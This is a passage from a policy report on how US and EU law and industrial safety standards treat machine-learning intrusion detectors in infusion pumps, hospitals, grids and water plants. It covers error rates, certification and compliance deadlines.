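A detector's model of normal traffic goes out of date when a hospital changes its order system, so the manufacturer will want to retrain it. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. FDA guidance from 2017 includes an exception for changes that only strengthen security and have no other effect on the device. Retraining a detector that only raises alarms might qualify, but retraining one that blocks commands probably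 wouldn't, because that changes which orders reach the patient.

The safer reading of the FDA's 2026 guidance is that retraining an intrusion detector needs the full documentation. The guidance could mislead a manufacturer because it recommends much shorter paperwork for changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity, and among these it lists "a change to an algorithm" that leaves the architecture, software structure and connectivity alone. Retraining a detector fits that description. But the FDA was probably thinking of algorithms that, for example, analyse a heart rhythm, since it also intends to focus its review on changes to security controls, and an intrusion detector's algorithm is the security control.

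Another route is a predetermined change control plan. Congress created it in section 515C of the Act, in the same 2022 law as section 524B. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA's guidance on these plans for devices that use AI, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts. For the pump's detector, they might look like this:

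- **Description of the changes.** The manufacturer may retrain the model on genuine commands from additional hospitals. The inputs and the actions that the detector can take stay the same.
- **Protocol for making them.** Testers keep a set of commands and attacks that the developers never use for training. The manufacturer releases the new model only if it rejects no more urgent commands than the old one and still catches every attack in the set. It goes to 1 percent of pumps first, and the manufacturer can restore the old version.
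- **Assessment of their impact.** The manufacturer considers what could go wrong, such as an intruder's traffic ending up in the training data as normal, and how the protocol would reveal it.

Section 515C lets the FDA require that a change control plan include performance requirements, so a maximum error rate could become binding on a particular product. That is as close as American device law comes to setting one. The manufacturer would usually propose the rate, and its usefulness would depend on how well the test commands represent those used in real hospitals. The plan covers only the changes it describes. If recognising a new attack requires data that the model doesn't use, the manufacturer must follow the ordinary rules for device changes.

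### When a hospital buys its own network monitor

Most of the products in the earlier cases ran on the hospital's network or its office computers. American law defines a medical device by its medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease, so a general network monitor normally doesn't count as a medical device. The FDA therefore does not review it before sale, and section 524B does not apply to it. The vendor's duties come mostly from its contract with the hospital.

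A hospital must report a patient's death to the FDA if a pump might have contributed to it. If such a monitor cut off a pump and the patient died, the report would be filed under the pump, which may be one more reason such mistakes are hard to find in public records.

The hospital's own duties come mainly from the Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. It requires hospitals to analyse the risks to electronic patient records, record and examine activity in the systems that hold them, review the logs regularly, and identify and respond to security incidents. The rule sets no detection rate and no deadline for noticing an intruder, so a hospital can comply without a learned detector or with a poor one. Because the rule protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of patient information, a pump that holds no patient records may fall outside it, although the order system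 that controls the pump is covered. If the monitor's vendor can see patient data in the traffic it copies, HIPAA also binds the vendor.

HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) proposed much more specific duties, including encryption, yearly penetration tests, and controls that monitor activity in real time and alert staff to signs of an intruder. The monitoring duty would come close to requiring intrusion detection, but it specifies no error rate. HHS estimated that the rule would cost hospitals, insurers and their contractors about $2.25 billion a year and would pay for itself if it prevented 202 large data breaches annually, which is 30 percent of all large breaches in a year with many and 59 percent in a year with few. HHS acknowledged that malicious software can change drug doses or shut down devices in use, but it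 counted savings only in breaches and records, so its analysis assigns no cost to an interrupted infusion, whether an attacker or a false alarm caused it.

The proposal is still not law. HHS received nearly 5,000 comments on it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. The government's regulatory agenda now lists the rule as a "long-term action" (McDermott, *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, 2026). LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers for older people, explains that agencies expect no action on such rules within 12 months and that the dates are typically aspirational. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) suspect that HHS will finalise only the less controversial parts. If HHS did publish a final rule in July 2027, hospitals would have 240 days to comply, until about March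 2028. HHS says the current rule applies until then.

### The European counterpart

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. Its first annex requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including for information security, and to protect devices as far as possible against unauthorised access that could stop them working as intended. Manufacturers must also tell hospitals what network and security measures the device needs. A private certification company, called a notified body, checks higher-risk devices such as infusion pumps before sale.

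The accompanying guidance, MDCG 2019-16, comes from a committee of national authorities. It describes security functions that a device may need, such as activity logs and malware protection, and divides responsibility among the manufacturer, the company that installs the network and the hospital. It also notes that security can endanger patients by being too strict as well as too weak, for example if it locks a clinician out of a device in an emergency. A false alarm that blocks a drug order endangers patients in the same way. Neither the regulation nor the guidance sets an acceptable error rate.

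Manufacturers can sell many devices certified under the previous EU rules until the end of 2027 or 2028, but only if they make no significant change to the design or intended purpose. A manufacturer that adds a detector to such a device, or retrains an existing detector so that it blocks different commands, would have to show that the change is not significant. As in the United States, a network monitor without a medical purpose is not a medical device, but the EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act may apply to it.

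The time limits in all these texts apply to other tasks than detection.

| Text | Time limits |
|---|---|
| Section 524B | Patches for critical flaws "as soon as possible" |
| FDA guidance, not binding | Repeated security tests, for example every year |
| Proposed HIPAA revision | Penetration tests every 12 months, and plans to restore key systems within 72 hours |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturers report serious incidents within 15 days, a death within ten and a serious public health threat within two |

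EU reporting deadlines start when the manufacturer learns of an incident, so they may never start if the detector misses an attack and staff blame a worn sensor.

### What vendors, hospitals and researchers find missing

In the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), companies that make health record systems object that the HIPAA proposal refers to "authoritative sources" for encryption and passwords without naming any. They accept that HHS wants rules that don't depend on one technology, but point out that its guidance on data breaches has long referred to specific NIST publications. They want HHS to name the health sector's own security practices, which a joint government and industry programme maintains. The main documents for those practices date from 2023, however.

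Hospitals object more to the cost. *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026) describes a letter in which more than 100 health care organisations, led by CHIME, an association of hospital technology executives, asked HHS to withdraw the proposal. Security experts worry instead that hospitals remain exposed while regulators hesitate. According to *Experts say healthcare faces cybersecurity crisis* (Geller, 2026), they blame regulatory failures, tight budgets and mergers among companies that many hospitals depend on.

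Mitra and colleagues found that manufacturers often don't disclose even which learning method a device uses. The software list that section 524B requires might show which machine learning library a pump contains, but not what traffic the manufacturer used to train the detector or which attacks were missing from that traffic. A hospital needs those facts to judge whether the claimed error rate will hold on its own network.

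A standard test method would be more useful than a single legal maximum for missed attacks, which would not solve the problem because manufacturers could meet it by choosing an easy benchmark. The method could require manufacturers to leave whole types of attack out of training, as Kus and colleagues did, to test on data from a hospital that supplied no training data, and to report false alarms during emergencies separately. The vendors' argument about encryption applies here too, since the FDA could refer to such a method in its guidance without prescribing a particular kind of detector.

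## What industrial security rules and EU product law ask of intrusion detection

Medical device rules set no limit on how often an intrusion detector may fail. Engineers in industrial plants have worked with such limits on emergency shutdown systems for decades. A refinery, for example, may require a shutdown system to fail less than once in 1,000 times it has to act. Industrial network security rules set no such limit for intrusion detectors, but they require monitoring and restrict how it may affect the plant. EU product law adds an inspection before sale.

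### Security levels in IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is the main international series of security standards for industrial control systems. Separate parts cover plant owners, complete control systems, individual components and service companies. According to IEC, the part on service companies lists the security capabilities a contractor can offer the plant during installation and maintenance. The standards are voluntary, but owners often write them into contracts.

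An owner divides the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and controls the connections between them. Each zone then gets a target security level based on the kind of attacker it has to withstand.

| Security level | Attacker | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who misuses the system casually or by accident | Not required |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple methods and few resources | Required |
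| 3 | A skilled attacker who knows industrial systems and has moderate resources | Required |
| 4 | A skilled, highly motivated attacker with extensive resources | Required |

Security level 2 is the target for most industrial zones, and safety-critical ones may need level 3, according to the reference page *IEC 62443*. At level 1, a component only has to support an investigation after an incident. *Meaning of the security levels*, by SEW-Eurodrive, a maker of industrial motors and drives, describes this requirement as collecting forensic evidence and providing it on request.

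From level 2 upwards, the control system must be able to monitor its security mechanisms continuously and to detect, characterise and report breaches "in a timely manner" (requirement SR 6.2). The Art of Service's *62443-3-3-FR6-SR-6-2*, an unofficial paraphrase, lists passive network monitoring as one suitable method. The standard does not define "timely" or set a minimum share of attacks that the monitoring must catch. Two plants could therefore both meet level 3 even if one's detector caught 90 percent of attacks on its pumps and the other's caught 2 percent.

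The matching requirement for individual components is that other equipment can monitor them. CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft European amendment, would change that requirement, probably to align the standard with new EU product law.

### An inline detector and the essential function rule

The part on complete systems also bars security measures from harming the essential functions of a plant that has to keep running, unless a risk assessment supports doing so. iTeh Standards' *IEC 62443-3-3:2013*, a catalogue summary, lists support for essential functions among the general constraints, so the rule applies to every security measure, including monitoring. In practice, the essential functions are the safety system, process control, and the operators' ability to see and change what the plant is doing.

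Under the standard, for example, accounts that operators need for essential functions must never lock, even briefly. If the device guarding a zone fails and blocks all traffic, the essential functions inside must keep working. A flood of messages must not stop the safety system from acting.

Suppose a water plant puts a learned detector inline between the control room and the controllers, and operators send 200 commands a day. If the detector blocks 0.001 percent of harmless messages, it blocks a genuine command about once every 500 days. The four small models that Hakim and colleagues tested flagged about 0.7 percent of harmless traffic on the network they were trained on, a rate that would block 1.4 genuine commands a day. On the unfamiliar Gotham network, the best of them flagged 34 percent, which would block 68 a day.

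Blocked readings matter less than blocked commands, because a controller usually reports the same value again a second later, while an order to stop a pump may go out only once. Operators would probably notice that the pump was still running and send the order again, but the detector would likely reject the second order too, because it would look the same.

Such a detector breaks the rule unless the owner can justify it with a risk assessment. Like the infusion pump calculation, that assessment depends on how often attackers will send forged commands, which nobody knows. The owner can avoid the problem by having the detector raise alarms without blocking, or block only message types that no essential function uses, such as an upload of new controller software outside a maintenance window. The owner can also move the detector to the connection between the plant and the office network. A false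 alarm there might interrupt a production report or a contractor's remote session, but the control room would keep working. This is also a good place to stop intruders, since the attackers at Petro Rabigh reached the plant network from the office side.

Exempting essential messages leaves a gap, because those are the messages a capable attacker most wants to forge. Authentication and fixed limits in the controllers have to cover them, as with trip messages in a substation.

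### Monitoring inside the American grid's control networks

Security monitoring is becoming a legal duty on the US electricity grid. NERC, which writes the grid's reliability standards, already required large operators to monitor traffic crossing the boundary of their control networks, but an intruder who got past that boundary could move around unobserved. The 2020 SolarWinds compromise made this gap obvious, because the malware arrived in a trusted vendor's software update.

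The new standard, CIP-015-1, requires monitoring inside the boundary. Owners must collect data on connections, devices and communications, use at least one method to detect anomalous activity, and evaluate what they detect to decide on further action. They must also keep the data on anomalies and protect it from tampering. Owners choose the method, so a learned detector, a fixed rule set or a list of permitted connections could all qualify.

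The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved the standard in June 2025. It covers all high-impact systems and the medium-impact systems that outside networks can reach (FERC, 2025). High-impact systems are mainly the control centres of large grid operators, and medium-impact ones include very large power stations and major substations. Small wind and solar farms are generally low-impact, so the standard would not have covered most sites like the Polish ones where attackers wrecked the grid controllers.

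The deadlines are some way off:

- FERC's approval took effect on 2 September 2025, which started the clock, as Miller (2025) explains.
- The standard itself takes effect on 1 October 2028, according to Brooks, in *NERC CIP-015-1 Is Approved*. Brooks writes for Dragos, which sells monitoring software for industrial networks.
- Control centres have to comply on that date under NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2024).
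- Many other owners get two more years, according to Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems*. That takes them to October 2030.

FERC also found the standard too narrow because it does not cover the systems outside the boundary that control logins or doors. An intruder could take over these systems and then enter through a connection that appears trusted. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that FERC gave NERC 12 months from the order's effective date, until early September 2026, to propose extending the standard to those systems.

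CIP-015-1 sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false alarm rate. But it requires owners to evaluate the anomalies they detect, so false alarms add to their compliance work as well as their operational work. In the earlier substation example, a false alarm rate of 1 percent produced 43,200 false alarms a day. An owner could reasonably group these alarms or raise the detector's threshold. However, an owner who wants fewer anomalies to account for in an audit has a motive to raise the threshold further than the risk justifies, and no requirement in the standard would reveal how many attacks the detector then missed.

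The NIST guide to operational technology security applies to a much wider range of plants, but it is guidance with no deadline. Its third revision dates from September 2023. Besides the advice on sensors and learning periods described at the start, it contains an overlay, which adapts the US government's general catalogue of security controls to industrial equipment. Under its guidance on system monitoring, owners should make sure that their tools do not impair the plant's performance. This is close to the essential function rule but has no exception based on a risk assessment.

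### Principles for AI in operational technology

Neither IEC 62443 nor the NERC standard distinguishes learned detectors from other kinds. On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies from seven countries published voluntary guidance specifically for machine learning, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It covers any learned system in a plant, from maintenance forecasts to threat detection. Several companies that sell detection products, including Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, contributed to it.

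The guidance warns that alarm errors can cause unnecessary downtime or safety incidents and can distract operators into further mistakes. As Axelsson argued, false positives need to be weighed against the base rate, and the guidance tells owners to find out how many false positives and false negatives to expect and how the false positives compare with "the base rate of true positives". But the agencies give no acceptable rate. In their worked example, a fictional company buys an AI system that predicts generator failures. The company wants 25 percent less downtime and 15 percent lower maintenance costs, and limits the system to 80 percent of the network's bandwidth. It requires only that false alarms be "rare" and give the operator some context.

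CISA notes that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of industrial equipment, and that this matters more when the system takes part in control. It also recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. A learned detector that blocks messages in a substation is hard to reconcile with this advice, because no person can approve a decision within 3 ms and the detector would have to act alone.

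The preferred network design also favors passive detectors. Data should flow out of the control network to the AI system, which should have no standing connection back in. A detector that commands a firewall inside the plant needs a path back.

The advice on fallback is the hardest to apply to intrusion detection. The advice is that owners should set thresholds at which the plant goes back to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's performance falls too low. Owners can check a maintenance forecast because they eventually learn whether the generator failed. But they rarely learn of attacks that an intrusion detector missed, so the only figure they have is its count of false alarms. A detector that has drifted until it flags nothing would appear to have improved, because it raises no false alarms.

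The owner would have to stage attacks to find out whether the detector still catches them. Suppose the plant replays ten recorded attacks on a test network each month and goes back to fixed rules if the detector misses four or more. A detector that still catches 90 percent of such attacks would fail by chance about once in six and a half years. One that had dropped to 50 percent would have an 83 percent chance of failing in the first month. The test is cheap, but it only measures how well the detector catches attacks of the recorded kind.

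CISA writes in the guidance that software safety thresholds can shift from fixed limits to anomaly detection as an operator's processes mature. This seems premature, because in the SWaT results most of the learned detectors flagged harmless readings most of the time once the plant had changed. A fixed limit on the tank level would not have had this problem.

The agencies advise owners to check whether an established technology already meets the need before buying AI, and they say that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in a plant. They also acknowledge that existing AI standards mostly address office systems and that AI may not meet the safety standards plants already apply.

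### Failure targets under IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for functional safety, meaning safety that depends on equipment acting correctly when something goes wrong. A safety function detects a particular danger and brings the equipment to a safe state, for example when a pressure switch closes a valve. The standard defines four safety integrity levels. For a function that has to act less than about once a year, each level limits the average probability that it fails when needed.

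Safety integrity levels and the security levels in IEC 62443 both run from 1 to 4, but a safety integrity level limits how often equipment may fail, while a security level describes the attacker the equipment should withstand. *IEC 62443* cautions against substituting one for the other.

The last column of the table shows how many tests in a row a function would have to pass to demonstrate the weakest performance in each band with 95 percent confidence. The number is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *q*), rounded up, where *q* is the highest failure probability in the band.

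| Safety integrity level | Failures allowed when needed | Tests passed in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 | 29 |
| 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 | 299 |
| 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 2,995 |
| 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | 29,956 |

The best published results fall short of Level 1, though it looks within reach because a plant could stage 29 attacks in a few weeks. GeCo, the strongest detector in Wolsing's comparison, missed 13 of 114 attacks on four plants. That failure rate of 11.4 percent is just outside the band, even on data its designers had used during development. GeCo caught all 14 attacks on the BATADAL water network, but 14 successes can't rule out a true failure rate as high as 19 percent.

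Even if a better detector passed 29 tests next year, that would not be enough to establish its failure probability, because a failure probability describes random demands and an attacker can choose which attack to use. An engineer can test the float switch that closes a tank's inlet by lifting the float by hand and watching the valve close. The next rise in water will lift the float in the same way, whether a broken pump or an intruder caused it. The next attack on a plant, however, may be nothing like the 29 in the test, and an attacker who knows the detector's threshold can choose one that it misses every time.

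IEC 61508 treats software differently from parts such as valves. Worn parts fail at random, so engineers can estimate a failure rate, but a software error causes the same failure each time the same situation occurs. The standard therefore prescribes methods for designing and checking the program. These methods assume that engineers can state what the program should do and trace each requirement to the code, which nobody can do for the weights of a neural network. The 2010 edition mentions artificial intelligence only as a technique for correcting faults, and does not recommend it at safety integrity level 2 or above.

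The response to the alarm also counts towards the failure rate. If the detector catches 95 percent of attacks, the operator acts in time on 97 percent of the alarms and the valve closes 98 percent of the time, the whole chain works in 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98, or about 90.3 percent of cases, which barely meets level 1. Safety engineers commonly assume that an operator fails to act on an alarm about one time in ten. That alone uses up the entire level 1 allowance, even if the detector misses nothing.

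If alarms shut the plant down without an operator's decision, false alarms would cause needless shutdowns. GeCo raised four false alarms in about five days of SWaT data. At that rate, the plant would shut down needlessly some 280 times a year to guard against an attack that may never happen. The safety integrity levels limit failures to act and leave it to the owner to limit needless shutdowns, but restarting a chemical process has dangers of its own.

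So a learned detector can't replace a safety function today, and an owner who installs one should not treat it as a reason to remove or weaken a relief valve or a float switch. The detector can still reduce risk, but nobody can count that reduction in the safety calculation.

### What ISO and IEC propose for AI in safety functions

ISO and IEC have started to address learned models in safety equipment. Their 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, contains no requirements but sorts AI by how closely it is tied to a safety function. The examples in the table apply these categories to intrusion detection.

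| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety function | A detector that shuts down the plant |
| B | A tool for developing the safety function | A model that helps an engineer choose alarm limits |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it | An inline detector that can delay messages to the safety controllers |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A passive detector that works on a copy of the traffic |

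The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Class I covers models that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards, such as a small decision tree that a person can read in full. For class II, the existing standards are not enough, but known additional methods can fill the gap. For class III, no such methods exist yet. A large neural network that decides whether to shut down a plant based on network traffic would probably belong in class III.

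One way to use such a model anyway is to put a conventional safety function around it, so that it can suggest actions only within fixed limits. In a plant, a learned detector might slow a pump when it flags a possible attack, while a separate pressure switch, with its own proven failure rate, keeps the process safe whatever the detector does. The owner then counts only the pressure switch in the safety calculation. The same committee has been developing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn these ideas into requirements.

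### The cybersecurity exclusion in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify as high-risk by serving as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic or in critical digital infrastructure. This list does not include oil refineries or hospitals.

Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes safety components as systems, such as water pressure monitors, that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure or people's health and safety. It excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes". EU courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't override an article.

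*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, has since changed the article's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. Under a new paragraph, AI systems whose failure would endanger health and safety count as safety components even if their only purpose is something like automation or convenience. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* likewise concludes that the consequences of a malfunction can be enough without a safety purpose.

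Under the recital, classification therefore depends on a product's purpose, while under the second half of the definition it depends on the consequences of failure. A passive detector is not a safety component under either test, because if it fails the plant runs as before, with less monitoring. An inline detector in a waterworks may be intended solely for cybersecurity, yet it could endanger people by blocking the command that closes a chlorine valve. There is a good case that it is a safety component under the wording of the amended article, but no court has ruled on the question.

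The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May, seven weeks before the amendment, support the exclusion. They give the example of a system that monitors the communication networks of an electricity grid, flags suspicious traffic and alerts security staff, while running independently of the equipment that controls the grid. The Commission does not consider this system high-risk. The example covers only a passive detector, so it offers little guidance on one that blocks traffic.

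Detectors that watch the physical process are harder to classify. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the Commission treats an AI system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid operating data to support decisions on matters such as shutdowns. GeCo and the other process detectors read the same kind of data, and they react to a broken sensor as readily as to a falsified one. If operators use the alarms for both purposes, the detector is no longer solely for cybersecurity. But the draft also gives an example of anomaly detection in grid data that is not high-risk, because a human operator checks the results and the system only adds to the information available. The two examples differ so little that the same product could fall into either category depending on how the vendor describes it.

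Under the draft, adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission would also assess AI systems that work together for one purpose as a single system, so a vendor could not avoid the duties by selling the model that scores the traffic separately from the model that decides what to block. However, McCann FitzGerald explains that the category applies only if the plant's owner is a designated "critical entity" under another EU law, so the same detector can be high-risk in one waterworks and not in another.

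### Arguments for and against the exclusion

There are good reasons to exclude cybersecurity tools from the high-risk category. Vendors have to update detectors quickly when attacks change, and a full high-risk assessment could slow them down or discourage owners from installing a detector. The Cyber Resilience Act already covers the security of these products. If a passive detector fails, the worst direct consequence is that an attack goes unnoticed, as it would have without the detector. That last argument is weaker if the owner has dropped other protections because they expected the detector to catch intruders.

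The strongest reason against the exclusion is that it spares vendors the duties of high-risk status. Providers of high-risk systems must train and test them on data representative of the setting where customers will use them, state their accuracy in the instructions, and design them so that people can oversee them. These duties address failures that recur in the research on learned detectors, above all the collapse in performance on networks that supplied no training data. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, but a vendor that had to state its false alarm rate on a plant unlike the training network would find it hard to advertise 99 percent accuracy.

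The exclusion makes sense for passive detectors that only watch traffic. When a detector can block commands to physical equipment, its stated purpose matters much less than the consequences of a wrongly blocked command, such as a valve failing to close. The amended definition gives regulators a basis for treating such a detector as high-risk.

The exclusion in the recital also applies only to critical infrastructure. An AI system can still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside inspection under EU law. According to Open Legal Blog Archive's *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026), the draft guidance lists cybersecurity systems among those that may qualify this way. A detector built into an infusion pump could therefore be high-risk, while one that monitors the grid supplying the hospital is not.

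Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports on a Commission document that also treated AI-based cybersecurity components in wireless equipment as high-risk. The 2026 amendment probably narrows this, because a product no longer counts as high-risk if it needs an outside inspection solely for risks unrelated to health and safety. The amendment also moved industrial machinery to a separate list, so most of the Act's duties no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules.

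### Intrusion detection under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for nearly all hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Most manufacturers can assess their own products. Stricter rules apply to "important" products, which the Act divides into two classes. Antivirus programs and systems that collect security logs are in class I, where manufacturers can still self-assess if they follow recognised European standards. Intrusion detection and prevention systems, like firewalls, are in class II and need an outside assessment.

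The manufacturer can choose among three kinds of assessment. An inspection body can examine the design and a sample of the product, and the manufacturer then checks that later copies match. The body can instead approve and monitor the manufacturer's whole quality system. The third option is a European cybersecurity certificate of at least the "substantial" level, where a suitable scheme exists. Free and open-source detectors may avoid outside assessment if their developers publish the technical documentation.

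A product's class depends on its core function, so a controller does not become a class II product just because it contains a small detector. The Act does not cover medical devices, but it does cover a hospital's network monitor.

The inspection covers the security of the detector's own software, meaning whether it has known flaws, has secure default settings, protects its data, and can be fixed by the manufacturer for years after the sale. The Act doesn't require it to detect a given share of attacks. A secure detector that missed every attack could in principle pass, though European standards for this product group could add tests of what it detects.

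One of the Act's requirements is relevant to false alarms. Products must minimise their negative effect on the availability of services that other devices or networks provide. The drafters probably had in mind hijacked devices that criminals use to flood other people's networks. Read literally, the requirement also covers an intrusion prevention system that cuts off a pump by mistake. An inspector could therefore ask the manufacturer for false alarm rates on industrial traffic, although the Act gives no figure to compare them with.

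The Act also calls for automatic security updates by default where appropriate. Its recitals make an exception for professional networks, especially in critical and industrial settings, where an update could interfere with operations. The exception looks sensible after the CrowdStrike outage, but it means a plant's detector may run for months on an old model.

The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act overlap when a detector counts as high-risk AI. Under the 2026 amendment, a product that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act also satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but the AI Act's requirement to state accuracy still applies.

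### Dates for the EU duties

The amendment postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties because the technical standards and the national inspection arrangements were late. The duties for critical infrastructure would otherwise have applied from August 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: manufacturers report exploited flaws and severe security incidents |
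| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk duties for critical infrastructure |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: all remaining requirements, including the outside assessment |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, and the equivalent rules for machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | AI Act: older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

In December 2026, only the first row is in force. A company that sells an intrusion detector in the EU must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in it. This applies to products already on the market. A missed attack would not normally trigger a report, because the duty concerns flaws that let someone attack the product itself.

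High-risk AI systems already in use when the AI Act's duties for them begin to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2030, so public water utilities, which are common in Europe, can't rely on this exemption. Industrial equipment stays in use for a long time, so a private waterworks that installs a blocking detector in 2027 could run it into the 2040s without these duties. It is unclear whether retraining the detector on new traffic counts as a significant design change. This matters to owners because a detector that nobody retrains is likely to get worse as the plant changes.
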